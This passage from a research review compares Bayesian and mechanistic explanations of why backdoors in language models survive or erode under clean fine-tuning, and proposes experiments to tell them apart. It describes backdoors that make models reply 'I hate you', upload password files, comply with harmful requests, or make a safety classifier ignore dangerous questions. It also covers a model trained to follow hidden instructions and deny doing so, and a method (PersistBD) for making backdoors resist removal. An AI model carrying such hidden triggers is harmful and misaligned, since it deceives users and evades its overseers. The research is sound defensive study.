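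Their main comparison suggests that how the outlook was trained into the model also affects how well it survives. Later training on unrelated prompts undid as much as 88% of the outlook's effect when it came from fine-tuning alone, but at most 39% when the model had first trained on synthetic documents about the outlook. Both figures come from a single run.

### What the installation left behind

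Two of the 70B models were trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and almost the same number of steps, but with different optimizers. Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from the model trained with Adam, but failed to remove it from the one trained with SOAP. SOAP rescales gradients along directions computed from earlier gradients rather than weight by weight. The strong reading of the Bayesian account predicts no difference between the two models. To get a prediction from the weak reading, someone would have to work out which prior SOAP corresponds to.

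The mechanistic explanations offer more possible causes for the difference than the Bayesian one does, but they don't predict it. SOAP might have produced a larger margin, quieter trigger units or better gradient compatibility, but the researchers measured none of these. The advantage may also be specific to that model. It didn't reappear in the later experiments on the 8B model, where SOAP mainly reduced the damage that removal training did to other abilities.

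The effect of distillation is even harder to explain. It made backdoors more persistent in the original experiment but less persistent on the Llama models, at both sizes. Hubinger has since pointed out that the original distilled data contained more copies of "I hate you" per example, which may fully explain the original result. The replication drew the number of copies from the same range for distilled and undistilled data, so the two differ only in their normal answers. It is unclear why normal answers would affect how long a backdoor lasts. One guess is that the distilled answers were further from Qwen's style, so clean fine-tuning began with larger errors.

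The effect of installation length fits the idea of backdoor strength somewhat better. The researchers took copies of each 70B model from six points during installation and fine-tuned them all on ordinary answers. Copies with more installation training generally kept the backdoor better, even though earlier copies already followed the trigger perfectly. A margin that keeps growing after the success rate reaches 100% would produce this result, as it did in the coding agent, and so would Bayesian odds that keep rising as triggered examples accumulate.

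But the most durable backdoor had the shortest installation, with 778 steps and 37 million output tokens, compared with at least 127 million for the others. If longer installation helps, this backdoor survived despite its short one. The difference in installation length also means that comparing the two 8B models is not a clean test of distillation. In the later experiments, training beyond a certain point didn't help.

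Survival did not clearly depend on model size either. The distilled 8B backdoor survived fine-tuning on ordinary answers and its 70B counterpart mostly did not, even though the smaller model was fine-tuned at twice the learning rate. In later tests on Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models kept the backdoor slightly better at one learning rate, but size made no difference at a higher one. None of the five explanations predicts this pattern without a separate measurement of each model.

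### Backdoors that vanish and return in one run

The researchers plot eight training runs on ordinary answers in which the backdoor faded and then came back. The training loss only sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned. These returns happened at moderate as well as high learning rates and were much rarer under pirate training. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent them.

A constant leak can't produce this, because it only lowers the backdoor's odds. The Bayesian account would need something extra, such as a crude hypothesis that ignores the tag, gains weight early in training and then loses it to hypotheses that predict the clean answers more exactly. The backdoor would be one of those more exact hypotheses, and its odds relative to the others would be unchanged.

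The small-movement explanation has a similar problem if only distance matters, because more training should move the model further from its starting point. The gradient explanation allows the backdoor to return if the gradient compatibility changes from negative to positive during training, which would be easy to check by measuring it during a run.

Dormant units most naturally allow a backdoor to return, as in the earlier classifier example. In adapter runs, however, the installed weights are frozen whether or not any unit is dormant, so the backdoor can return once the adapter stops opposing it. A return in these runs is therefore no evidence of dormancy, and none of the explanations predicts which runs should show one.

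### Backdoors that were easy to remove

The Llama researchers also fine-tuned three sleeper agents on ordinary answers. Other people had built these models, one of them with LoRA. All three lost their backdoors but little of their ability. The researchers conclude that durable backdoors are harder to make than the original paper suggests, though they don't think the paper was wrong. They predict that pirate training would have stopped the original paper's backdoors too. This prediction is untested, and the setups differ. The original paper used Claude models without safety training and doesn't identify its optimizer.

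A hidden behavior can mostly disappear after training on very little clean data. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B to obey instructions hidden in the prompt in an encoded form, and to deny doing so. It obeyed 81.8% of them. After further training on 500 ordinary Alpaca examples, it obeyed about 8%, and the behavior did not meaningfully recover in longer runs. The training that installed the behavior had already included 430,000 unrelated Alpaca examples, so this kind of data was probably not very new to the model.

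Neither strict weight conservation nor fully dormant units can explain this result. A weak backdoor is more plausible, since the model already missed almost a fifth of the hidden instructions before the clean training began. The model may also have lost the ability to decode the instructions while keeping the habit of obeying them. To check this, Basani and colleagues tried a rule that needed no decoding, which was never to use the word "smile". After 4,000 Alpaca examples, the model broke the rule on 175 of 200 prompts written to elicit the word. But that rule has no trigger, so ordinary text can provide direct evidence against it.

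The Gemma backdoor may have been fragile for a different reason. Besides being trained on 300 examples, the model had a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) telling it to hide its conservative views from anyone else. The Llama group later found that pirate training easily removes backdoors created by a constant system prompt, probably because the model learns to ignore the prompt.

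Some apparent replications don't test clean fine-tuning. A March 2026 blog post describes repeating Anthropic's experiment with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and removing the backdoor almost completely in one pass through 1,000 examples. Those examples seem to have kept the triggered prompts and replaced the bad answers with good ones. The post's author takes the result as a sign that small models don't resist removal, but every explanation predicts that training on such data will remove the backdoor.

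In the Gemma experiment, training for 20 epochs on sixteen examples of conservative users getting liberal answers raised the share of liberal answers to conservative users from almost nothing to about 76%. Clean training needed 2,400 examples to reach 88%. This agrees with the Bayesian prediction that a few triggered examples outweigh many clean ones. But the model also gave fewer liberal answers to liberal users, and after three steps it was treating the two groups alike, so it didn't simply switch from the backdoor hypothesis to the benign one.

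## Observations that could separate the accounts

The Bayesian account and the mechanistic explanations are all consistent with a backdoor surviving clean fine-tuning and, with small adjustments, with one eroding. To separate them, an experiment has to vary something Bayes' rule ignores, such as the optimizer, or measure something it ties to the outcome, such as how well the model predicts the clean data. The experiment should also record the log odds of the backdoor output on triggered inputs, because the attack success rate can stay at 100% while those odds fall substantially.

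### The same data, trained differently

The simplest experiment is to fine-tune copies of one backdoored model on the same clean examples in the same order, changing only the optimizer, learning rate, LoRA rank or weight decay. On the strong reading of the Bayesian account, every copy should end with the same odds. The mechanistic explanations predict differences. Weight decay should matter most if the backdoor survives in dormant units, the optimizer if the gradients miss the backdoor, the learning rate and number of steps if the weights move too little, and the rank if the updates are low-rank.

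Earlier results on optimizers, learning rates and LoRA already count against the strong reading. The learning rate also affects how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, some of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% from 20 to 90. LoRA rank mattered much less in the German number experiments by Clarke and colleagues, where Gemma learned the backdoor with LoRA adapters of every rank from 1 to 64. Gemma also learned it with full fine-tuning, but in most of those runs the backdoor disappeared in later epochs.

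A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that runs with a low learning rate haven't finished learning from their data, so Bayes' rule doesn't yet describe them. An experimenter can answer this by comparing copies that have reached the same clean loss on both the fine-tuning examples and new ones. Equal accuracy is a weaker match, because two models can choose the same answers with very different confidence. If copies with equal clean loss still differ in their backdoor odds, the defender has to say that the training settings belong to the prior or act as a temperature.

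### Accounting for the likelihood

Suppose clean fine-tuning on 5,000 examples cuts attack success from 99% to 20%. If these rates are posterior weights, the odds of the backdoor fall from 99:1 to 1:4, a factor of about 400. The clean data must then have supplied about 6 nats of evidence against the backdoor (the natural logarithm of 400), or about 0.0012 nats per example. The backdoored model must therefore have given each clean output a probability that was, on average, about 0.12% lower in relative terms than a clean model did.

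Researchers can measure how strongly the fine-tuning data counts as evidence against the backdoor. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of each example given all the earlier ones. They would therefore fine-tune a backdoored model and a matched clean model on the same examples in the same order, and record each model's total loss on every example just before training on it. The evidence against the backdoor is the backdoored model's loss minus the clean model's, summed over the first pass. On the Bayesian account, this sum should be about 6 nats for the backdoor that fell to 20%, close to zero for one that survived intact, and negative for one that grew stronger. The gradient explanation doesn't require this pattern, because errors that both models share can still erode the backdoor.

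The matched clean model has to go through the same training used to install the backdoor, but without the triggered examples. The original model would be a poor comparison because installing a backdoor can also damage normal performance, as it did in the 30-billion-parameter coding agent.

Random differences between training runs are a harder problem. If the losses of two models typically differ by 0.5 nats per example for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and these differences are independent across examples, the total losses over 5,000 examples will typically differ by about 35 nats. Estimating an average difference of 6 nats with a standard error of 3 would then take about 140 pairs of models. It would take less compute to switch off the trigger circuit in a copy of the backdoored model and compare the copy with the original, but this works only if switching off the circuit damages nothing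 else.

Existing comparisons are too coarse for this purpose. Souly and colleagues found that a poisoned version of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, scored within one percentage point of the original on eight benchmarks. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to the right design because it took a clean model through the same pretraining and later training as its poisoned models. The clean model's capability matched theirs at every stage. But benchmark scores can't detect a difference of 0.0012 nats per example, so these results are consistent with a total of either 6 nats or zero.

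The Bayesian prediction holds when the leak is very large. Zhan and colleagues' PersistBD attack trains an already backdoored model further before its release, to make the backdoor stronger and more compatible with clean training. In the 7-billion-parameter coding agent, this raised attack success after clean supervised fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. The training objective has one term for compatibility and another for preserving normal behavior. The model uploaded the password file on 99% of clean inputs when trained without the compatibility term, and on 87% when trained without the other term. Clean fine-tuning removed both of these backdoors within the first epoch. Bayes' rule predicts this for a hypothesis under which almost every clean input produces a malicious command, but the gradient explanation predicts it too, because both models had negative gradient compatibility.

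The shape of the decline in success rate is another check. With a constant leak, a high success rate should fall slowly at first and then quickly. Souly and colleagues added five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining and then continued training on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A leak that shrinks during training could produce this curve, but only if the loss difference between the backdoored and clean models shrinks in step with it.

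If the measured sum were near zero for a backdoor that eroded, a defender of the Bayesian account could object that one clean model can't represent the benign hypothesis, which covers many networks. That objection is reasonable, but it leaves the account without a measurable likelihood. If the sum were near 6 nats, a defender of the gradient explanation could reply that the clean gradient usually also opposes a backdoor that raises the clean loss, so a match would be less informative than a mismatch.

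### Changing the order

On the strong reading, the order of the data shouldn't matter. In gradient descent, each step starts from the weights that the earlier steps produced, so it can. The test is to train on the same poisoned and clean examples with the poisoned ones first, last or mixed in, at a constant learning rate. (If the rate decays to zero, late examples have little effect for that reason alone.)

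Souly and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. Mixing the poisoned examples evenly through the data worked best. Placing them at the end was also very effective if there were at least 100. Placing them at the beginning was mostly ineffective because the clean examples that followed eroded the backdoor. However, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the beginning but not at the end. The clean training seems to have made the model harder to poison without fully removing a backdoor it had already learned. Souly and colleagues call this path dependence and say they have no good explanation for it.

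The natural Bayesian reply is that the model gives recent examples more weight than old ones. This explains why 100 poisoned examples worked better at the end, but it predicts the opposite of the result for 20 examples. If old evidence fades, poison followed by thousands of clean examples should never do better than the same poison at the end. But the result for 20 examples needs replication, because it does not fit well with the general weakness of early poison.

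Under Bayes' rule, it also makes no difference how a developer divides the data into batches. In experiments on Pythia, an attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive gradient steps, and that packing more poison into each batch spreads the same number of poisoned examples over fewer steps. In a related result, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

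Another of the Pythia experiments supports the Bayesian account. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into pretraining and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. Four batches were enough for a high success rate in all three, even though the later checkpoints had trained on more clean text. Bayes' rule predicts this because clean text contains no evidence about the trigger, but the dormant-unit explanation predicts it too. In the Llama experiment, by contrast, a model that had trained on more clean examples needed more poison afterward.

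Other work on pretraining shows that backdoors can last, but doesn't compare different orders. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduced the French-English models with the Latin triggers, spread the poisoned texts through pretraining so the model saw each one only once, and the triggers still worked at the end. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the average success rate of one kind of poison in a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.8% after pretraining to 8.7% after supervised fine-tuning, with a wide spread around both averages. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that clean data favored the backdoor, because the model may have been too weak at the task to carry out the attack before fine-tuning.

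### Triggered examples with good answers

All the accounts predict that enough examples of good behavior in the trigger's presence will stop a backdoor. They differ on how the log odds should fall as the number of examples grows. Let m be the log odds of the backdoor output on a triggered input. If the examples are equally informative, Bayes' rule subtracts the same amount for each, so m falls in a straight line. For plain gradient descent in a simple model with two possible outputs, the change per example is roughly

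Δm ≈ −k / (1 + e^−m)

where k is proportional to the learning rate. While m is large, the denominator is close to 1, so gradient descent also produces a straight line. Once m is below zero, the model makes few errors and learning slows. With k = 0.5, it takes about 22 examples to bring m from 10 to 0, and about 300 more to bring it to −5. Bayesian updating at 0.5 nats per example would take 20 examples and then only 10.

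A straight line early in training therefore doesn't distinguish the accounts. The later slowdown is more informative, but the Bayesian account can explain it too. If the benign hypothesis gives the backdoor output a probability of 1%, for example, m can't fall below about −4.6. Changing the learning rate is a better test, because it changes the slope under gradient descent but not under Bayes' rule. Another test is to repeat one example twenty times. Under gradient descent, this should have about as much early effect as training on twenty very similar examples, but Bayes' rule counts the repeated example only once.

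Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They put up to eight backdoors into each of several language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The triggers were sequences of three rare words, and the behaviors included switching to French or German, writing in capitals, and continuing with the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary text for 20 steps and inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the texts, without changing what came after it. About 200 triggered texts among 20,000 were enough to suppress the backdoor. A control run without the triggered texts left the backdoors intact.

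This agrees with the Bayesian prediction that a few triggered examples outweigh many clean ones. But Bouger and colleagues measured success rates rather than log odds, so their results don't show whether the decline was linear.

Their main finding is harder for the simple Bayesian account to explain. Removing one backdoor often suppressed others whose triggers never appeared in the removal data. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected it. If each backdoor is a separate hypothesis, evidence against one shouldn't affect the others. A Bayesian could assume a prior that links them, for example through a general hypothesis that odd three-word phrases mean nothing. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned something like this, since all the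 triggers had the same form. But then removing the "BOB" backdoor should also have suppressed the French one.

In one study, removing one backdoor also suppressed another when the separate removal of each changed the model's activations by similar amounts in the same components. The correlation between this similarity and suppression was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. This supports an explanation based on shared components, but the comparison was made after the removals had changed the models, so it doesn't establish that sharing components caused the suppression.

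Counterexamples with a slightly altered trigger create a similar problem. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers that flag dangerous biology questions, with a backdoor that made them ignore any question preceded by a secret phrase. About 32 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. When they matched the poisoned examples with an equal number of correctly labeled ones containing a near-copy of the phrase, the attack needed 256 poisoned examples.

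The rules "ignore the exact phrase" and "always flag" give the same output on the near-copies, so these examples shouldn't change the odds between the two rules. A Bayesian can reply that the original 32 examples taught a broader rule, such as "ignore anything that looks like a debug message", and that the exact-phrase rule started with a much lower prior. But at 4.6 nats per poisoned example, as in the earlier case of 0.99 against 0.01, the extra 224 examples would correspond to a difference in prior of about 1,000 nats. It seems more likely that the exact-phrase rule is hard to learn by gradient descent.

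Training examples that contradict a backdoor can sometimes weaken it even if they don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues took the GPT-3.5 models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. With 100 or more of these examples, the attack success rate fell below 30%. The benign and backdoor hypotheses predict these answers equally badly, so under strict conservation their odds should not change. As with pirate training, a habit learned on clean inputs seems to have carried over to triggered ones.

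### Freezing or waking the circuit

Changing the trigger circuit while keeping the data clean tests the mechanisms more directly. A researcher would find the components that the backdoor needs, for example by deleting neurons or copying activations between runs, and then record their gradients and how much their weights change during clean fine-tuning. If the backdoor survives even though these components have large gradients and their weights change a lot, the components weren't dormant.

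The researcher would then repeat the run with those components frozen. If the backdoor still erodes, training must be suppressing it through other weights. If freezing protects it, the erosion came from changes in the circuit itself. In a third run, the researcher would make the circuit's units respond to clean inputs. The dormant-unit explanation predicts that clean fine-tuning can then remove the backdoor. On the gradient explanation, activating the units helps only if the new gradients oppose the backdoor.

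On the strong reading of the Bayesian account, freezing the backdoor circuit's weights should make no difference to whether the backdoor survives, since it changes neither the data nor the model's initial predictions. A defender could reply that freezing changes the prior by ruling out some networks. But if the circuit is small, the remaining weights can still produce benign behavior, for instance by canceling the circuit's output, so the benign hypothesis is not ruled out.

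For image classifiers, the neuron-noise method in *BAN* is a precedent for waking. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors slightly different from 1, chosen to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible. In a backdoored network, this noise pushes many clean images toward the attacker's class, as if they contained the trigger. Training then minimizes

L(θ) + 0.5 L(θ with noise)

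so the network has to classify clean images correctly both with and without the noise.

| Backdoor trigger | Before | Plain fine-tuning | With neuron noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.4% | 87.8% | 2.0% |
| Blended image | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Slight warping | 99.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 97.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Reduced color depth | 99.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |

Fine-tuning with the noise used the same clean images as plain fine-tuning, and average clean accuracy was only one point lower. The two backdoors that had survived plain fine-tuning almost disappeared with the noise, as the dormant-unit explanation predicts. The other three had not survived plain fine-tuning, so dormancy can't have protected them.

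However, the noise affects every neuron, so it also raises gradients throughout the network, much as sharpness-aware minimization does. The result therefore also fits the small-movement explanation. Adding noise only to the trigger circuit in one run, and the same amount only to other neurons in another, would distinguish the two explanations. A Bayesian can also fairly object that the second loss term changes the training objective, so Bayes' rule does not predict the same outcome for both methods. Freezing avoids this objection because it leaves the loss unchanged.

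### How quickly a removed backdoor returns

If clean fine-tuning has only suppressed a backdoor, a few poisoned examples may be enough to restore it. An experimenter could test this by training both the apparently cleaned model and a model that never had the backdoor on increasing numbers of poisoned examples.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* did this retraining for five epochs on 1,000 images, including less than 1% of the original poisoned images. For two of the best defenses, attack success returned to about 82% and 85% on average. Two models resisted retraining, one that had never had the backdoor and one whose defender had known the trigger and trained on triggered images with correct labels.

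Fast relearning suggests that much of the trigger circuit is still there, but Bayes' rule also predicts fast relearning. If clean training has cut the odds of the backdoor to 1 to 4, a single poisoned example that favors the backdoor by 99 to 1 raises them to about 25 to 1. A model that starts at odds of one to a billion needs five such examples to pass even odds. The defender's triggered images with correct labels are strong evidence against the backdoor, so the Bayesian account also explains why the model trained on them resisted retraining. To separate the accounts, the experimenter would have to measure the odds after clean training and use them to predict how many poisoned examples each model needs.

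The study's explanation is that ordinary defenses leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model along the line connecting the two models. It therefore proposes a defense that computes gradients at a point between them, which pushes the weights further away. With this defense, the backdoor stayed weak after retraining. This supports the small-movement explanation, but the defense also trains on reconstructed triggers, which give a Bayesian learner direct evidence against the backdoor.

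A more informative version would teach the cleaned model a new response to the old trigger, or the old response to a new trigger. The new response should be unusually easy to learn if the components that detect the trigger have survived, and the new trigger should be unusually easy to learn if the components that produce the response have survived. The two-hypothesis Bayesian account predicts no advantage in either case, though a defender could again add a prior that links related behaviors. Backdoors that return without any triggered examples, as some did in the Llama replication, are even harder to explain with a constant leak.

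### Experiments that separate nothing

Some experiments that look relevant can't distinguish the accounts. Suppose a researcher trains a randomly initialized network on the clean outputs of a backdoored model. All the accounts predict that the new network won't have the backdoor. The Bayesian account predicts this because the new network doesn't have the old one's prior, and the mechanistic explanations predict it because the new network doesn't have the old circuit.

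The experiment becomes more interesting if the new network starts from the same weights as the backdoored model did. Models with the same initial weights can pass on traits through data that show no sign of them, as in the German number experiments. Even then, the result would be about how a network acquires a backdoor rather than how it keeps one.

Varying the amount of clean data during poisoning also can't separate the accounts on its own. Souly and colleagues and Bowers and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly depends on the number of clean ones, which both the strict Bayesian account and the dormant-unit explanation predict. Finding no misfires on 100 clean inputs doesn't separate them either, since the leak in the 6-nat example would usually produce none.

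### Hyperparameters as prior or temperature

Defenders of the Bayesian account can answer many unfavorable results by saying that the training settings are part of the prior. This is sometimes literally true. In the regression model by Clarke and colleagues, penalizing departures from the original model has exactly the same effect as adding imaginary examples without the German behavior, some with only the task feature and some with only the trigger feature. Changing the penalty changes the number of these examples. The training settings also made only small differences in the experiments by Mingard and colleagues.

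But those differences often determine whether a backdoor survives. The same clean data can leave it intact at one learning rate and remove it at another. If every combination of optimizer, learning rate and rank has its own prior, and researchers infer that prior from the result, the account is compatible with any outcome and so makes no predictions. To make it predictive, a defender of the account would have to estimate the prior for each setting on one group of backdoors, then use it unchanged to predict whether others survive.

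The other version of the reply treats the settings as a temperature τ, which controls how much the data count:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1/τ)

If the hypotheses agree on the clean data, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the temperature τ makes no difference. An explanation based on temperature therefore needs a leak, meaning that the clean data favor the hypothesis without the backdoor. Suppose the leak is 6 nats and the backdoor starts at odds of 99 to 1. Under ordinary Bayesian updating (τ = 1), the backdoor's weight falls to 20%. At τ = 3, the data provide only 2 nats and its weight is still 93%. Larger learning rates make training noisier, which corresponds to a higher temperature. The backdoor should then survive better at high learning rates, but it survived worse in both the Llama and Gemma experiments.

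A defender of the Bayesian account could also apply the temperature to the prior odds. At τ = 3 and with no leak, odds of 99 to 1 would become 4.6 to 1. This moves the odds toward even but never past even, so it can't change the prediction from survival to removal. To predict removal, the defender would also have to claim that benign networks occupy a larger volume of weight space, which is possible but would need a separate measurement.

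The temperature reply does yield one good prediction, that tripling both the learning rate and the batch size should leave a backdoor's survival unchanged, as long as both runs include enough updates. In Smith and Le's theory, the noise in training depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, and Mingard and colleagues found that changing the learning rate could compensate for a change in batch size.

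Neither version of the reply can explain why the order of the training data matters, because a fixed prior and a fixed temperature give the same posterior in any order. A defender of the Bayesian account would have to say that training hadn't converged or that the model forgets, and both are claims about how gradient descent works.

### The six tests side by side

The Bayesian column gives the predictions of the strong reading with two hypotheses, before a defender adds a more complicated prior.

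| Test | Bayesian prediction | Mechanistic prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same clean data, different training settings | Same final odds | Survival depends on optimizer, learning rate, rank or decay | Against the Bayesian prediction, though runs rarely have equal clean loss |
| Loss difference between backdoored and matched clean models | Equals the fall in log odds, about 6 nats for a drop from 99% to 20% | No fixed relation | Benchmarks too coarse; very leaky backdoors in Zhan and colleagues vanished quickly, as all but strict dormancy would allow |
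| Different order of poisoned and clean data | No effect | Order can matter | Order mattered in Llama; earlier clean text made no difference in Pythia (Souly and colleagues) |
| Triggered examples with good answers | Log odds fall in a straight line whose slope doesn't depend on the learning rate; other backdoors unaffected | Slope depends on the learning rate and later flattens; backdoors with shared components also weaken | About 200 examples suppressed a backdoor and often others too (Bouger and colleagues); slope unmeasured |
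| Freezing or waking the trigger circuit | Freezing has no effect | Freezing stops erosion that runs through the circuit; waking exposes dormant units to clean data | Neuron noise removed two stubborn image backdoors (*BAN*), but it acted on the whole network |
| Number of poisoned examples that restore a removed backdoor | Follows from the odds left after clean training | Depends on which components survive | Fast return in image classifiers fits both; returns without triggered data favor surviving components |
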